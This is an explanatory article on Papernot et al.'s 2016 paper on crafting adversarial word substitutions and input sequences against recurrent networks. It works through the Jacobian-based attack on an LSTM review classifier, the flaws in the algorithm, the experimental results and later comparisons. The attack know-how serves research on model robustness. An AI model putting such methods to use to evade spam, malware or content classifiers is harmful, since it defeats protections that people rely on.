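# Papernot et al. 2016, "Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks"

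## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* is a 2016 paper on machine learning security by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University and Ananthram Swami and Richard Harang of the US Army Research Laboratory. It is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. By 2016, researchers knew several ways to make such inputs for image classifiers. The four authors asked whether the same methods would work on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read their input one step at a time and so suit text and other sequential data. They called an altered input to an RNN an adversarial sequence.

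Papernot and his colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 28 April 2016 and published it that autumn at MILCOM, a conference on military communications. IEEE's *MILCOM 2016* (2016) lists it in the track on cyber security and trusted computing at the Baltimore meeting of 1 to 3 November, and dblp's *35th MILCOM 2016* (2016) gives its pages as 49 to 54. They presented the six-page paper as initial efforts, with experiments that amounted to a "preliminary validation" of the approach. The Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research. As far as they knew, all earlier work on crafting adversarial examples for neural networks had attacked classifiers, most often in computer vision.

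### Adversarial examples in early 2016

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and a mathematical form. Theorists are still at work on why they exist, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the 2013 paper with the first empirical observation. Take an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f, and a wrong label l that the attacker would like to see. Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

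minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition requires the wrong label, and the second keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard because a network's output is a non-convex function of its input. They approximated a solution by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimizer, to minimize c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l), a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss on the wrong label. They searched for a constant c at which the label flipped.

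Every network tested could be fooled. On the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, too small for a person to notice, and in the printed examples the network labeled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise was much less effective at causing errors. Handwritten digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1 were hardly readable, yet a network still labeled about half of them correctly, while crafted changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore mattered far more than its size, and an attacker needed a way to find the right direction.

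L-BFGS found it slowly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss of a model with parameters θ on input x with correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓ J, has one number per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

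They argue that so crude a step works because networks behave much like linear functions. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where m is now the average size of a weight. With 784 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the sum rises by about 0.78. With ten times as many inputs it rises by 7.8, though no single input has moved by more than 0.01. At ε = 0.25, FGSM drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%. FGSM is fast, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared some months after the RNN preprint, pointed out that it does not aim for the smallest perturbation.

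Goodfellow and colleagues named the LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, among the designs that engineers deliberately make "very linear" to make them easier to train. If the linear explanation is right, recurrent networks should be vulnerable too. Goodfellow and colleagues ran their experiments on images, so in early 2016 this prediction still needed testing.

### The forward derivative

Papernot, McDaniel and Swami already had an attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is based on the forward derivative, their name for the Jacobian of the function F that the network has learned. The Jacobian is a table in which each entry ∂F_j/∂x_i is the rate at which output j changes as input i changes.

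They illustrated it with a toy network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. At the input (1, 0.37) the network's output was 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43) the output was 0.95, which rounds to 1, although the correct answer was still 0 because 0.43 rounds to 0. A plot of the derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike between those two points and is nearly flat where either input is close to 0. An attacker who can compute the derivative can therefore tell where a small change to the input will alter the output most and where it will have little effect.

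For image classifiers, they used the table of derivatives to rank pixels. A pixel scored well if brightening it would raise the output for the class the attacker wanted and lower the combined output for all the others. The algorithm changed the highest-scoring pair of pixels, recomputed the derivatives, and repeated this until the label changed or it reached a limit. On handwritten digits, it produced the chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time, and a successful attack changed on average 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784.

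Papernot and colleagues listed two differences between their forward derivative and the gradients used in ordinary training. They differentiated the network itself rather than its cost function, and they did so with respect to the input rather than the parameters. Only the first difference separates their method from FGSM, which also differentiates with respect to the input. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which has one derivative per input coordinate, while the forward derivative, or Jacobian, has one per input coordinate for every class. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of those per-class derivatives, so the Jacobian holds more information, and an attacker can use it to pick out inputs that favor a particular class.

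The authors considered their approach much more powerful than earlier gradient methods. That advantage shrinks when there are only two classes, as in the 2016 paper's text experiment. In a standard two-class model, the loss gradient already points along the difference between the two classes' scores, and there is no third class to avoid.

The attacks also differ in that FGSM changes every pixel slightly, whereas the 2015 attack changed a few pixels to full intensity. The second approach is easier to apply to text, since nobody can change every word of a sentence by a small amount. But the 2015 method covered only feedforward networks, in which signals run from input to output without loops. The 2015 paper's discussion section excluded recurrent networks because the forward derivative "must be adapted to accommodate such networks". The 2016 paper set out to make that adaptation.

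### Networks that read sequences

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step of the input. In its simplest form the update is

h(t) = tanh(w · h(t−1) + w_in · x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t−1) is the state from the previous step, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The weights w and w_in and the offset b are fixed by training and stay the same at every step. When the network reads a film review, the state after the tenth word depends on all ten words, and a change to the second word affects every state that follows. The authors wanted to attack both recurrent networks that produce a single label for the whole sequence, such as "positive" or "negative", and those that produce an output at each step, as a forecasting model would.

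Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long inputs because the derivative of a late state with respect to an early input is a product with one factor for each step in between. When those factors are smaller than one, the product quickly shrinks toward zero. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with a memory cell. The network mostly adds to the cell instead of overwriting it, and learned switches called gates control what enters and leaves. This also helps an attacker, because gradients can reach the early words during an attack just as they can during training.

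A neural network processes numbers, so each word is usually represented by a list of numbers called a word embedding. A review becomes a table with one row per word, and in the 2016 paper each row had 128 numbers. At the other end of the network, a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the logits. They had found in 2015 that softmax produces extreme derivative values, which made their ranking of pixels less accurate. Using the logits doesn't change the predicted class, because the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

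### Two obstacles

The first obstacle was that recurrent networks contain a loop. The 2015 method computes the forward derivative layer by layer, differentiating the first hidden layer with respect to the input, then the second layer in terms of the first, and so on up to the output. In a recurrent network the hidden layer feeds into itself, so its state h appears on both sides of the update equation and the chain rule seems to have no place to start. Papernot et al. unfolded the loop, writing it out as one long chain of steps. Researchers had trained recurrent networks in much this way since the late 1980s, so the difficulty came more from how the 2015 method was formulated than from the mathematics.

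The finite vocabulary was a harder problem. An attacker can compute which way to move each of a word's 128 coordinates, but the point a short way off in that direction almost certainly doesn't match any word in the model's dictionary. Pixel values are also discrete, since a typical digital image stores each one as one of 256 levels, but the levels are so close together that this hardly matters. In one demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, about the size of a single level. Rounding to the nearest word, however, can require a large move in the embedding space, and a gradient reliably predicts only the effect of small moves.

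A small change is also harder to define for discrete inputs. For images, a short distance between two lists of pixel values is a reasonable proxy for a change people won't notice, and researchers can test this. When Papernot and colleagues showed altered digits to paid online volunteers, the volunteers correctly named about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits. But readers notice a replaced word at once, however close its embedding is to the old one, and a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, in which case the model's new answer may be right. The authors could count the changed words, but they left preserving grammar and meaning, and making the changes indistinguishable to people, to future work.

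### The attacker

The paper assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's architecture and all its trained parameters. The attacker alters only the input, after training is over. The 2015 paper had ranked attackers on five levels, from those who have both the training data and the full network down to those who have only collected some of its inputs and outputs. The attacker in the 2016 paper is at the second-highest level, with the network but not the training data. The attack relies on knowing the parameters because every entry of the Jacobian depends on them. Papernot et al. acknowledged that outsiders without some access to the system hosting the model would often be unable to learn them.

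Papernot et al. had several uses of recurrent networks in mind, including analyzing the sentiment of intelligence reports, classifying malware and forecasting financial markets. In each case, someone could gain from a wrong output but may not control the input. A malware author can rewrite the program at leisure before sending it out, while someone trying to distort a market forecast would have to influence the prices or news used as input. Discrete inputs are also a stricter constraint for malware, because the altered program still has to run.

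## How does the attack work?

An attacker who knows a network's parameters can write the attack as an optimization problem. For classifiers, Szegedy and his co-authors had already done this, with a wrong label as the condition for success. A forecasting network outputs a sequence of numbers instead of a label, and those numbers will almost never equal a chosen target exactly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore required only that the output come close to the target:

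x* = x + z, where z has the smallest ‖z‖ such that ‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ

Here x is the original sequence, z is the change, f(x + z) is the network's output on the altered sequence, y* is the output sequence the attacker wants, and Δ is the error the attacker will accept. Papernot et al. suggested the number of altered steps as one possible measure of ‖z‖. A review with three replaced words then has a change of size 3, whatever the words are. When the network is a classifier, the condition is again that the label changes.

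This formula doesn't require x + z to consist of real words. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) includes that condition in its statement of the general problem. Papernot et al. enforced it in their algorithm, which takes every replacement from the model's dictionary. The algorithm changes one word at a time and stops as soon as the label changes, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change.

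### The Jacobian of an unfolded network

The attacker first needs the network's Jacobian. Take a network with one hidden unit that reads three numbers. Unfolded, its loop becomes a chain:

h(1) = tanh(w · h(0) + w_in · x(1) + b)

h(2) = tanh(w · h(1) + w_in · x(2) + b)

h(3) = tanh(w · h(2) + w_in · x(3) + b)

y(3) = w_out · h(3) + b_y

No quantity depends on itself any more, so the chain rule applies. Write s(t) for the slope of tanh at step t, which equals 1 − h(t)². The derivatives of the last output are then

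∂y(3)/∂x(3) = w_out · s(3) · w_in

∂y(3)/∂x(2) = w_out · s(3) · w · s(2) · w_in

∂y(3)/∂x(1) = w_out · s(3) · w · s(2) · w · s(1) · w_in

Each step further back adds one factor of w and one slope. Suppose that w_in and w_out are 1, that w is 0.5, and that the hidden states are close to zero, where the slope of tanh is about 1. The full Jacobian is then approximately:

| | y(1) | y(2) | y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
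| x(1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x(2) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x(3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros appear because an input cannot affect an output that the network has already produced. In a network with many hidden units, the weights become matrices, but the products have the same form. Papernot et al. wrote out the nested expression for y(j) and relied on the chain rule to differentiate it. In their experiments, they used Theano, a Python library that differentiates formulas automatically.

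Papernot et al. cited two papers from the 1980s for unfolding. Mozer (1989), in *A Focused Backpropagation Algorithm for Temporal Pattern Recognition*, described how to copy a network's layers once for each element of the sequence while keeping the weights equal across the copies, and he credited the idea to earlier work. Werbos (1988), in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*, treated the same neuron at two times as two variables, which is equivalent. He also differentiated a recurrent model of natural gas markets to find the sources of uncertainty in its forecasts, and he checked his conclusions by perturbing the model directly. Papernot et al. turned much the same sensitivity analysis into an attack.

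FGSM needed no new derivation for recurrent networks. Papernot et al. noted that Goodfellow and colleagues had already used it on a model with recurrent connections, and that it works on any recurrent network whose loss is differentiable and whose inputs are continuous. Words are not continuous, so the attack on text needed a further step.

The film-review classifier has an LSTM layer, a layer that averages the LSTM's outputs over all the words, and a two-class softmax layer. A word therefore affects the prediction through the average of its effects on the LSTM's output at every step, which are zero for the steps before the word appears. Each word is a list of 128 numbers, so each entry J[i, j] of the Jacobian also has 128 numbers, one for each coordinate of word i. For a review of 71 words, about the average length, the Jacobian has 71 × 2 × 128 = 18,176 numbers.

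### Choosing a replacement word

The printed algorithm takes the network f, a review x and the dictionary D, and works as follows:

1. Record the class y that the network assigns to x.
2. Make a working copy of the review, x*.
3. While the network still assigns x* to class y, repeat steps 4 to 6.
4. Select a word position i in x*.
5. Find the dictionary word whose embedding z minimizes ‖sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J(x)[i, y])‖.
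6. Put that word in position i.
7. When the class has changed, return x*.

Step 5 is the sign-matching rule. The list J(x)[i, y] gives, for each coordinate of word i, how fast the logit of the current class rises as that coordinate increases. To lower the logit, the attacker should decrease the coordinates with a positive derivative and increase those with a negative one. No dictionary word is likely to do this in all 128 coordinates, so the algorithm looks for the word that comes closest, comparing only signs. A coordinate that moves the right way adds nothing to the score and one that moves the wrong way adds a difference of 2, so with the ordinary Euclidean norm a word with k wrong signs scores 2√k, and the word with the fewest wrong signs scores lowest.

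In the printed version, the norm bars are outside the "arg min", so step 5 would return a length instead of a word. The list above puts the bars inside, as Rosenberg and colleagues did when they restated the rule.

Having only two classes makes the attack simpler. The two probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "positive" raises that of "negative" by the same amount, and the attacker needs the derivatives for only one class. With ten digit classes, lowering the score for "7" could favor any of the other nine digits, so Papernot and colleagues had to combine the derivatives of all the classes in their 2015 attack on images.

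This argument is exact for probabilities, but the algorithm uses logits, which don't have a fixed sum. Suppose the current class has a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 1. If a new word lowers them to 1.5 and 0, the current class's probability rises from 73% to 82% even though its logit fell, because the gap between the logits widened. Using the derivative of the difference between the two logits would avoid the problem. In practice the error is probably small, since standard training of a two-class softmax layer pushes the weights for the two classes in opposite directions.

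### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only four coordinates. The gradient of the current class's logit with respect to the selected word is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4), and the word's embedding is (0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.0). The dictionary offers three replacements:

| Word | Embedding | Old word minus new word | Correct signs | Score | Estimated change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.0, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0 | −0.12 |
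| B | (−0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.1, −0.1, −0.8) | 2 | 2.83 | −0.79 |
| C | (1.1, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1) | (−1.0, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 3 | 2 | +0.43 |

The last column is a first-order estimate, made from the gradient alone. For a single input, the estimate is the change in the input times the derivative of the output (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*). For a word, the attacker adds up these products over the coordinates, which gives −0.05 − 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.12 for A and −0.50 + 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.32 = −0.79 for B.

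The rule picks A because all four of its signs are right, although the estimated effect of B is more than six times as large. B has the wrong sign only in the two coordinates that matter least, and its moves there are small. The rule ignores this because it discards the sizes of both the gradient and the move. If A were not in the dictionary, the rule would pick C, which is expected to raise the logit and make the network more confident in its original answer. The algorithm would still accept C because it never checks whether a replacement helped.

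However, a first-order estimate is most reliable for small moves. B is 1.29 away from the old word and A only 0.2, so the estimate for B is less certain. But A's closeness doesn't affect its score. A word ten times as far away in the same direction would also score 0, and the algorithm has no way to choose between them.

With 128 coordinates, perfect matches should be very rare. If the signs were independent coin flips, the best of 10,000 words would match about 85 of the 128. Learned embeddings aren't random, and strongly positive or negative words may well match more.

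The coin-flip case also exposes a flaw in the rule as printed. The old word is in the dictionary, and its difference from itself is zero in every coordinate, which gives it a score of √128, or about 11.3. A word with 43 wrong signs scores 13.1, which is worse, so the search would return the old word and the loop would never end. An implementation can avoid this by excluding the old word or by adding up absolute differences instead of using the Euclidean norm. The sum is 128 for the old word and 86 for the new one. The paper doesn't mention either fix or name the norm used.

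### Gaps in the algorithm

Step 4 doesn't specify how the attacker selects a word. The choice affects how many words the attack has to change, because some words influence the verdict much more than others. Later researchers interpreted the step differently. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an attacker who goes through the words of the review, while Gao and colleagues describe one who picks a position at random. In *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, a student project at Stanford, Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon reimplemented the attack and changed the most recent words first, reasoning that an LSTM's memory is finite. Another option is to start with the words that have the largest derivatives in the Jacobian.

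Unlike the 2015 attack, the loop also has no limit, so it runs forever if no replacement changes the label. Reimplementations of the text attack add one. Anderson and colleagues allowed at most 35 changed words in reviews that they had cut to 250 words. The version in OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking text models, has a default limit of 100 iterations, according to the toolkit's documentation, *Attackers API*.

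Another gap concerns where the attacker evaluates the Jacobian. Step 5 uses J(x), the derivatives at the original review, even after several words have changed. Taken literally, this means the attacker computes the Jacobian only once per review, which saves computation. But each replacement changes the hidden states that follow it, and therefore the slopes and gate values used to compute the derivatives, so the signs can become outdated. The 2015 attack avoided this by recomputing the derivatives in every round. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), also describes the text attack with the Jacobian evaluated at the altered input. That version should choose better words, but it requires a new Jacobian for each change.

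The paper's explanation of the rule also contradicts its algorithm. According to the explanation, the sign of new minus old should match the sign of the Jacobian. The algorithm uses old minus new, and only this order lowers the logit. If old minus new has the same sign as the gradient in every coordinate, then new minus old has the opposite sign, so every product in the first-order estimate is negative and the logit falls. Word A, for example, has an estimate of −0.12. Under the explanation's order, the word that matches in every coordinate would be (0.2, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1), A's mirror image across the old word, and its estimate is +0.12. The error probably comes from the paper's statement that the Jacobian's sign gives the direction that reduces the current class's probability, when it gives the direction that raises that class's logit. Rosenberg and colleagues repeat this statement next to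 a formula with the correct order. Anderson and colleagues add the missing minus sign.

The survey and Gao and colleagues describe the attack without the sign-matching rule. In their version, it moves the word's embedding to a new point and then takes the dictionary word nearest to that point. In the example, a step of 0.1 per coordinate against the gradient's signs lands exactly on A, so the two methods agree. A step of 1 lands at (−0.9, 1.3, −1.2, 1.0), where the nearest word is B. Gao and colleagues object that the nearest word may be irrelevant to the original, because words with similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings. This objection applies even more to the printed rule, which doesn't require the new embedding to be near the old one.

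### Changing an output sequence

When a network outputs a sequence of numbers, an attacker may want to change one part of the output and leave the rest alone. To change output step j, Papernot et al. look for inputs with a large derivative for that step and comparatively small derivatives for the others. In the three-step table above, x(3) is the obvious choice for changing y(3), because it affects no other output. The best choice for changing y(2) is x(2), but it also moves y(3) by half as much. An attacker could cancel this side effect by moving x(3) half as far in the opposite direction, though Papernot et al. describe only how to select influential inputs, not this correction.

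The inputs in this experiment are ordinary numbers, so the attacker can change them by any amount and needs no dictionary. Papernot et al. tested the method on a network that reads five values at each of ten steps and outputs three values at each step. Its Jacobian has 50 × 30 = 1,500 entries, of which 675 must be zero because the input comes after the output. The authors give no formula for weighing a large effect on the chosen step against small effects elsewhere. They do specify a direction for the change:

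sgn(J[i, j]) × sgn(y*_j)

This works in some cases and fails in others. Suppose that the current output is 0.5, the target is 0.2 and the derivative is positive. Both signs are positive, so the rule raises the input. The output then rises above 0.5 and moves away from the target. The rule fails in this way whenever the target lies between zero and the current output, and if the target is exactly zero it gives no direction at all. What matters is whether the target is above or below the current output, so the direction should be

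sgn(J[i, j]) × sgn(y*_j − f_j(x))

In the example, y*_j − f_j(x) is −0.3, and the corrected rule lowers the input as it should. The two rules agree when the target is further from zero than the current output or on the other side of zero, so the printed rule can work in a demonstration with suitable targets. Neither rule gives the size of the change, but the derivative provides an estimate. If the derivative is 0.6, then to first order the input has to fall by 0.5 for the output to fall by 0.3.

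## What did the experiments show, and how far do the results hold?

Papernot and his colleagues tested their method on the film-review classifier and on a small network that they trained on artificial number sequences. They reported a success rate only for the film-review classifier.

### The film-review experiment

The reviews came from the Large Movie Review Dataset, a public collection of 50,000 IMDB reviews labeled positive or negative. Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 of them and tested it on another 500. Their dictionary had 10,000 frequent words and one special entry for all other words. The LSTM correctly classified 100% of the training reviews and 78.21% of the test reviews.

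They then attacked the 2,000 training reviews. The model misclassified all of them after an average of 9.18 word changes per review, about 13% of the average review's 71.06 words.

The average of 9.18 replaced words is a better measure of the attack than the 100% success rate. The algorithm has no limit on replacements, so a review counts as a success whether it took two or fifty. An attacker who may rewrite an entire review can nearly always get the label they want, with or without a gradient. However, the authors don't report how widely the number of replacements varied around the average, so a few words may have been enough for most reviews while others needed a near-total rewrite.

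Papernot et al. print one altered review. The attack replaced "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night," and the network then misclassified the review. They describe the algorithm as "inserting" words with highly positive connotations, but it only replaces words. The altered review still has ten words but no longer has a grammatical subject.

Most people would find the new sentence odd but still read it as a complaint, so the correct label hasn't changed and the network's answer is an error. But a model that ignored word order and added up a positive or negative weight for each word could make the same mistake, so the example doesn't show a weakness specific to recurrent networks.

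This example is also easy to judge because only one word changed. If nine words of a 71-word complaint were replaced with words like "excellent" and "wonderful", some readers might reasonably call the result a mixed review. The authors didn't ask anyone to label the altered reviews, although three of them had run such a test on altered digits the year before.

### Why the reviews were so short

An average of 71 words per review is low for this dataset. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used all 50,000 reviews in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* and reported an average of 325.6 words.

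The explanation is probably a tutorial for Theano, the library that Papernot and his colleagues used. They don't cite the tutorial, but they very likely started from its code. *LSTM Networks for Sentiment Analysis*, from Deep Learning Tutorials, describes a model for the same dataset with the same design, including the averaging layer. A copy of the tutorial's script adapted for a course also fits the 2016 experiment. It has a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 numbers, it discards every review of 100 words or more, and the suggested test uses 500 reviews.

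Because the model has an averaging layer, each word contributes less in a longer review. A single word counts for roughly four and a half times as much in a 71-word review as in a 326-word one. If the attack always had to change 13% of the words, a 326-word review would need about 42 changes.

Another research group later compared the 2016 attack with its own method on IMDB reviews. Both fooled the model every time, but the 2016 attack changed an average of 51.25 words per review, compared with 11.25 for the newer method. The 2016 attack's average was also more than five times the one reported in the original paper. Longer reviews could account for most of that increase, though the two tests may have differed in other ways too.

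### Training data and missing comparisons

Without any attack, the network classified 100% of its training reviews correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews. This gap is a sign that it had overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training reviews instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. By comparison, a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on 25,000 reviews from the same collection reached 90.1% accuracy on unseen reviews.

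Papernot and colleagues report attacks only on reviews that the network had trained on, yet the attacker they describe targets a finished model making predictions on new inputs. It's hard to tell which way this affects the result. Training pushes the two logits far apart on the training reviews, which should make those reviews harder to flip than new ones. But an overfitted network may rely on a few incidental words in each training review, so replacing one of them might be enough to flip it. Attacking the 500 test reviews would have taken little extra work and helped settle the question.

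The experiment also lacks a comparison with random replacement. Some reviews would change label if an attacker swapped in arbitrary words, and without knowing how many, readers can't say how much of the result comes from the Jacobian. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, made this comparison for an attack of their own, which replaces about 10% of a text's words with near-synonyms. Their LSTM classifiers had the following accuracy:

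| Task | Original texts | Random changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Fake news detection | 93.1% | 94.6% | 30.0% |

Random changes made almost no difference, so in these models the damage came from the choice of words. The 2016 attack could use any word in the dictionary and used the gradient as a guide, so it probably also did more damage than random changes would have. The margin is unknown, and these LSTMs were far more accurate than the one in the 2016 experiment.

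Papernot and his colleagues called for further validation on other kinds of recurrent network and other datasets, and left attacks without access to the model's parameters to future work. Some of them had already attacked image classifiers without such access. They queried the unknown model for labels, trained a substitute model on those labels, and crafted adversarial examples against the substitute. This works because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

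Text attacks also transfer between models, though Kuleshov and colleagues found only a moderate effect. Yelp reviews altered to fool their LSTM reduced a word-based convolutional network's accuracy from 94.2% to 85.2%, and a deeper character-based network's from 94.9% to 91.0%.

### The artificial sequences

To train a simple recurrent network with sequence outputs, Papernot and colleagues generated 100 pairs of input and output sequences, each ten steps long. They drew the values at random, then adjusted them so that the outputs depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. After 400 passes through these data, the network's predictions closely matched the targets.

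Papernot et al. illustrate a single attack, which aimed to change one of the three output values at step 5 and another at step 8. Using the Jacobian, they made large changes to only two of the 50 input numbers, one at step 4 and one at step 6. These steps come one and two steps before the targeted outputs, matching the delays built into the data. The Jacobian thus identified the dependencies that the network should have learned.

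This experiment is a useful check that the derivatives of an unfolded network are informative, but it is an easy one because no dependency in the data spans more than two steps. A forecasting model may have to use information from much further back, where the product of derivatives can shrink toward zero. The experiment also sets no limit on the size of the input changes, which a real attacker would have to keep small enough to escape notice.

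The authors don't report the target values or the acceptable error Δ for this attack, or a success rate over many sequences. They left a detailed quantitative evaluation to future work, citing lack of space.

### A later test with a limit on changes

Yang and colleagues compared six attacks on text classifiers, including the 2016 method, which they called "Projected FGSM". Their version chooses word positions at random and then applies the sign-matching rule. They rated it high for efficiency, but it was the only one of the six they rated low for success.

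This is consistent with the 100% from 2016, because Yang and colleagues allowed only one to five changed words per text in their tests on word-based models. An attack that needs to change nine words in a 71-word review will usually fail under such a limit.

Choosing the positions at random wastes many of the changes. Yang and colleagues also tried a variant, Saliency-FGSM, that replaces the words with the largest gradients first, using the same replacement rule. On an LSTM that sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, this variant succeeded more often than Gumbel Attack, one of the two new methods their paper proposed.

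In a separate test on IMDB reviews, they ran several attacks on their convolutional network, which isn't recurrent, until the label changed. Saliency-FGSM had to change 9.2 words on average. The similarity to the 9.18 words in the 2016 paper is a coincidence, since 9.2 words are only about 3% of an average full-length review.

Greedy Attack, the other new method, needed to replace only 2.12 words on average. It masks each word of the review in turn and runs the model to find which words matter most. It then tries candidate replacements at those positions, again by running the model, and keeps the one that works best. In these experiments, the candidates were limited to words with embeddings close to the original word's. Greedy Attack therefore measures the effect of each replacement, while the sign-matching rule only estimates it from the direction of the gradient.

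The measurements require 526 runs of the model for a 326-word review with two positions to change and 100 candidates for each. The 2016 attack can choose a replacement with one gradient computation and a search through the dictionary, which is why it is rated highly for efficiency.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether people still understood the altered reviews. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled each text as positive, negative or neutral. A text counted as correctly labeled only if a majority chose the true label.

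| Attack | Average words changed | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.0% |
| Greedy Attack | 2.12 | 84.4% |
| Saliency-FGSM | 9.2 | 80.7% |

Most of the reviews kept their meaning for human readers after Saliency-FGSM changed them, so most of the model's new answers were real errors. But readers' accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points because the attack had changed or blurred the meaning of some reviews. The 2016 attack changed a much larger share of each review, so it may well have affected readers more.

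Yang and colleagues' formula for the sign-matching rule subtracts the old embedding from the new one, the same reversed order as in the 2016 paper's explanation. This may be only a misprint. Saliency-FGSM uses the same rule and flipped labels by changing about nine words, which would be surprising if the code Yang and colleagues ran had used the reversed order.

### Why odd words can change a verdict

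"Excellent" is a positive word, so it could plausibly push a classifier toward a positive label. Many successful replacements are harder to explain. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a reviewer complained that an excellent film of the same book already existed. Greedy Attack replaced "excellent" with "good", which weakened the praise, yet the label changed from negative to positive.

Kuleshov and colleagues give a similar example in a comparison with the 2016 attack. Their model rated a restaurant review of about 90 words 100% negative. Their method made it 93% positive by replacing ten words, mostly with related ones such as "fantastic" for "great" and "frustrated" for "disappointed". Without constraints on meaning or grammar, three replacements made it 97% positive: "traditions" for "used", "gs" for "to", and "quibble" for "not". None of the three new words is praise, and the first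 two turn the opening of the review into nonsense. They judged such unconstrained examples to be poor quality.

They produced the unconstrained version by switching off the constraints in their own search, which tries replacements and keeps the most effective one instead of using the sign-matching rule. The example therefore shows what an attack can do when any word is allowed, but the 2016 algorithm might have picked different words and needed more of them.

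Their explanation for such replacements is chance. When a dictionary is large and the training data are limited, some neutral words will happen to appear more often in one class than in the other. A model that learns from these data treats the accident as evidence, and an attacker can exploit it. In their derivation, the logarithm of the ratio between a neutral word's frequencies in the two classes is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance

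σ² = (1/D₀ + 1/D₁) · (1/p − 1)

D₀ and D₁ are the total numbers of words in the two classes, and p is the probability that any given word of text is the word in question. With V neutral words in the dictionary, the expected number whose log-ratio exceeds a threshold γ by luck alone is

V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The 2016 experiment's 2,000 training reviews had about 142,000 words in total, or 71,000 per class if the classes were balanced. If all 10,000 dictionary words were neutral and equally common, which is unrealistic, p would be 1/10,000 and σ would be about 0.53. By the formula, chance alone would then make about 960 of the words at least twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones (a log-ratio of at least 0.69), and about 960 others at least twice as common in negative reviews.

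The problem shrinks quickly with more data. With 25,000 reviews of 326 words each, σ falls to about 0.07, and almost no word of that frequency would reach the threshold. Chance still affects the many rarer words in a real dictionary, but much of the 2016 network's weakness could have come from its small training set.

Small datasets can't be the whole explanation, however, because synonym replacements also reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2% on the Yelp task, which had 560,000 training reviews. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that even close synonyms can differ in how often they really occur in each class. "Awfully", for example, appears both in "awfully great deal" and in "awfully bad". They also argue that once a network has turned words into embeddings, its later layers have the same weaknesses as an image classifier. In line with this, when they trained an LSTM for classifying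 gene sequences on slightly perturbed embeddings, its accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%.

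## How is it related to later attacks on text and language models?

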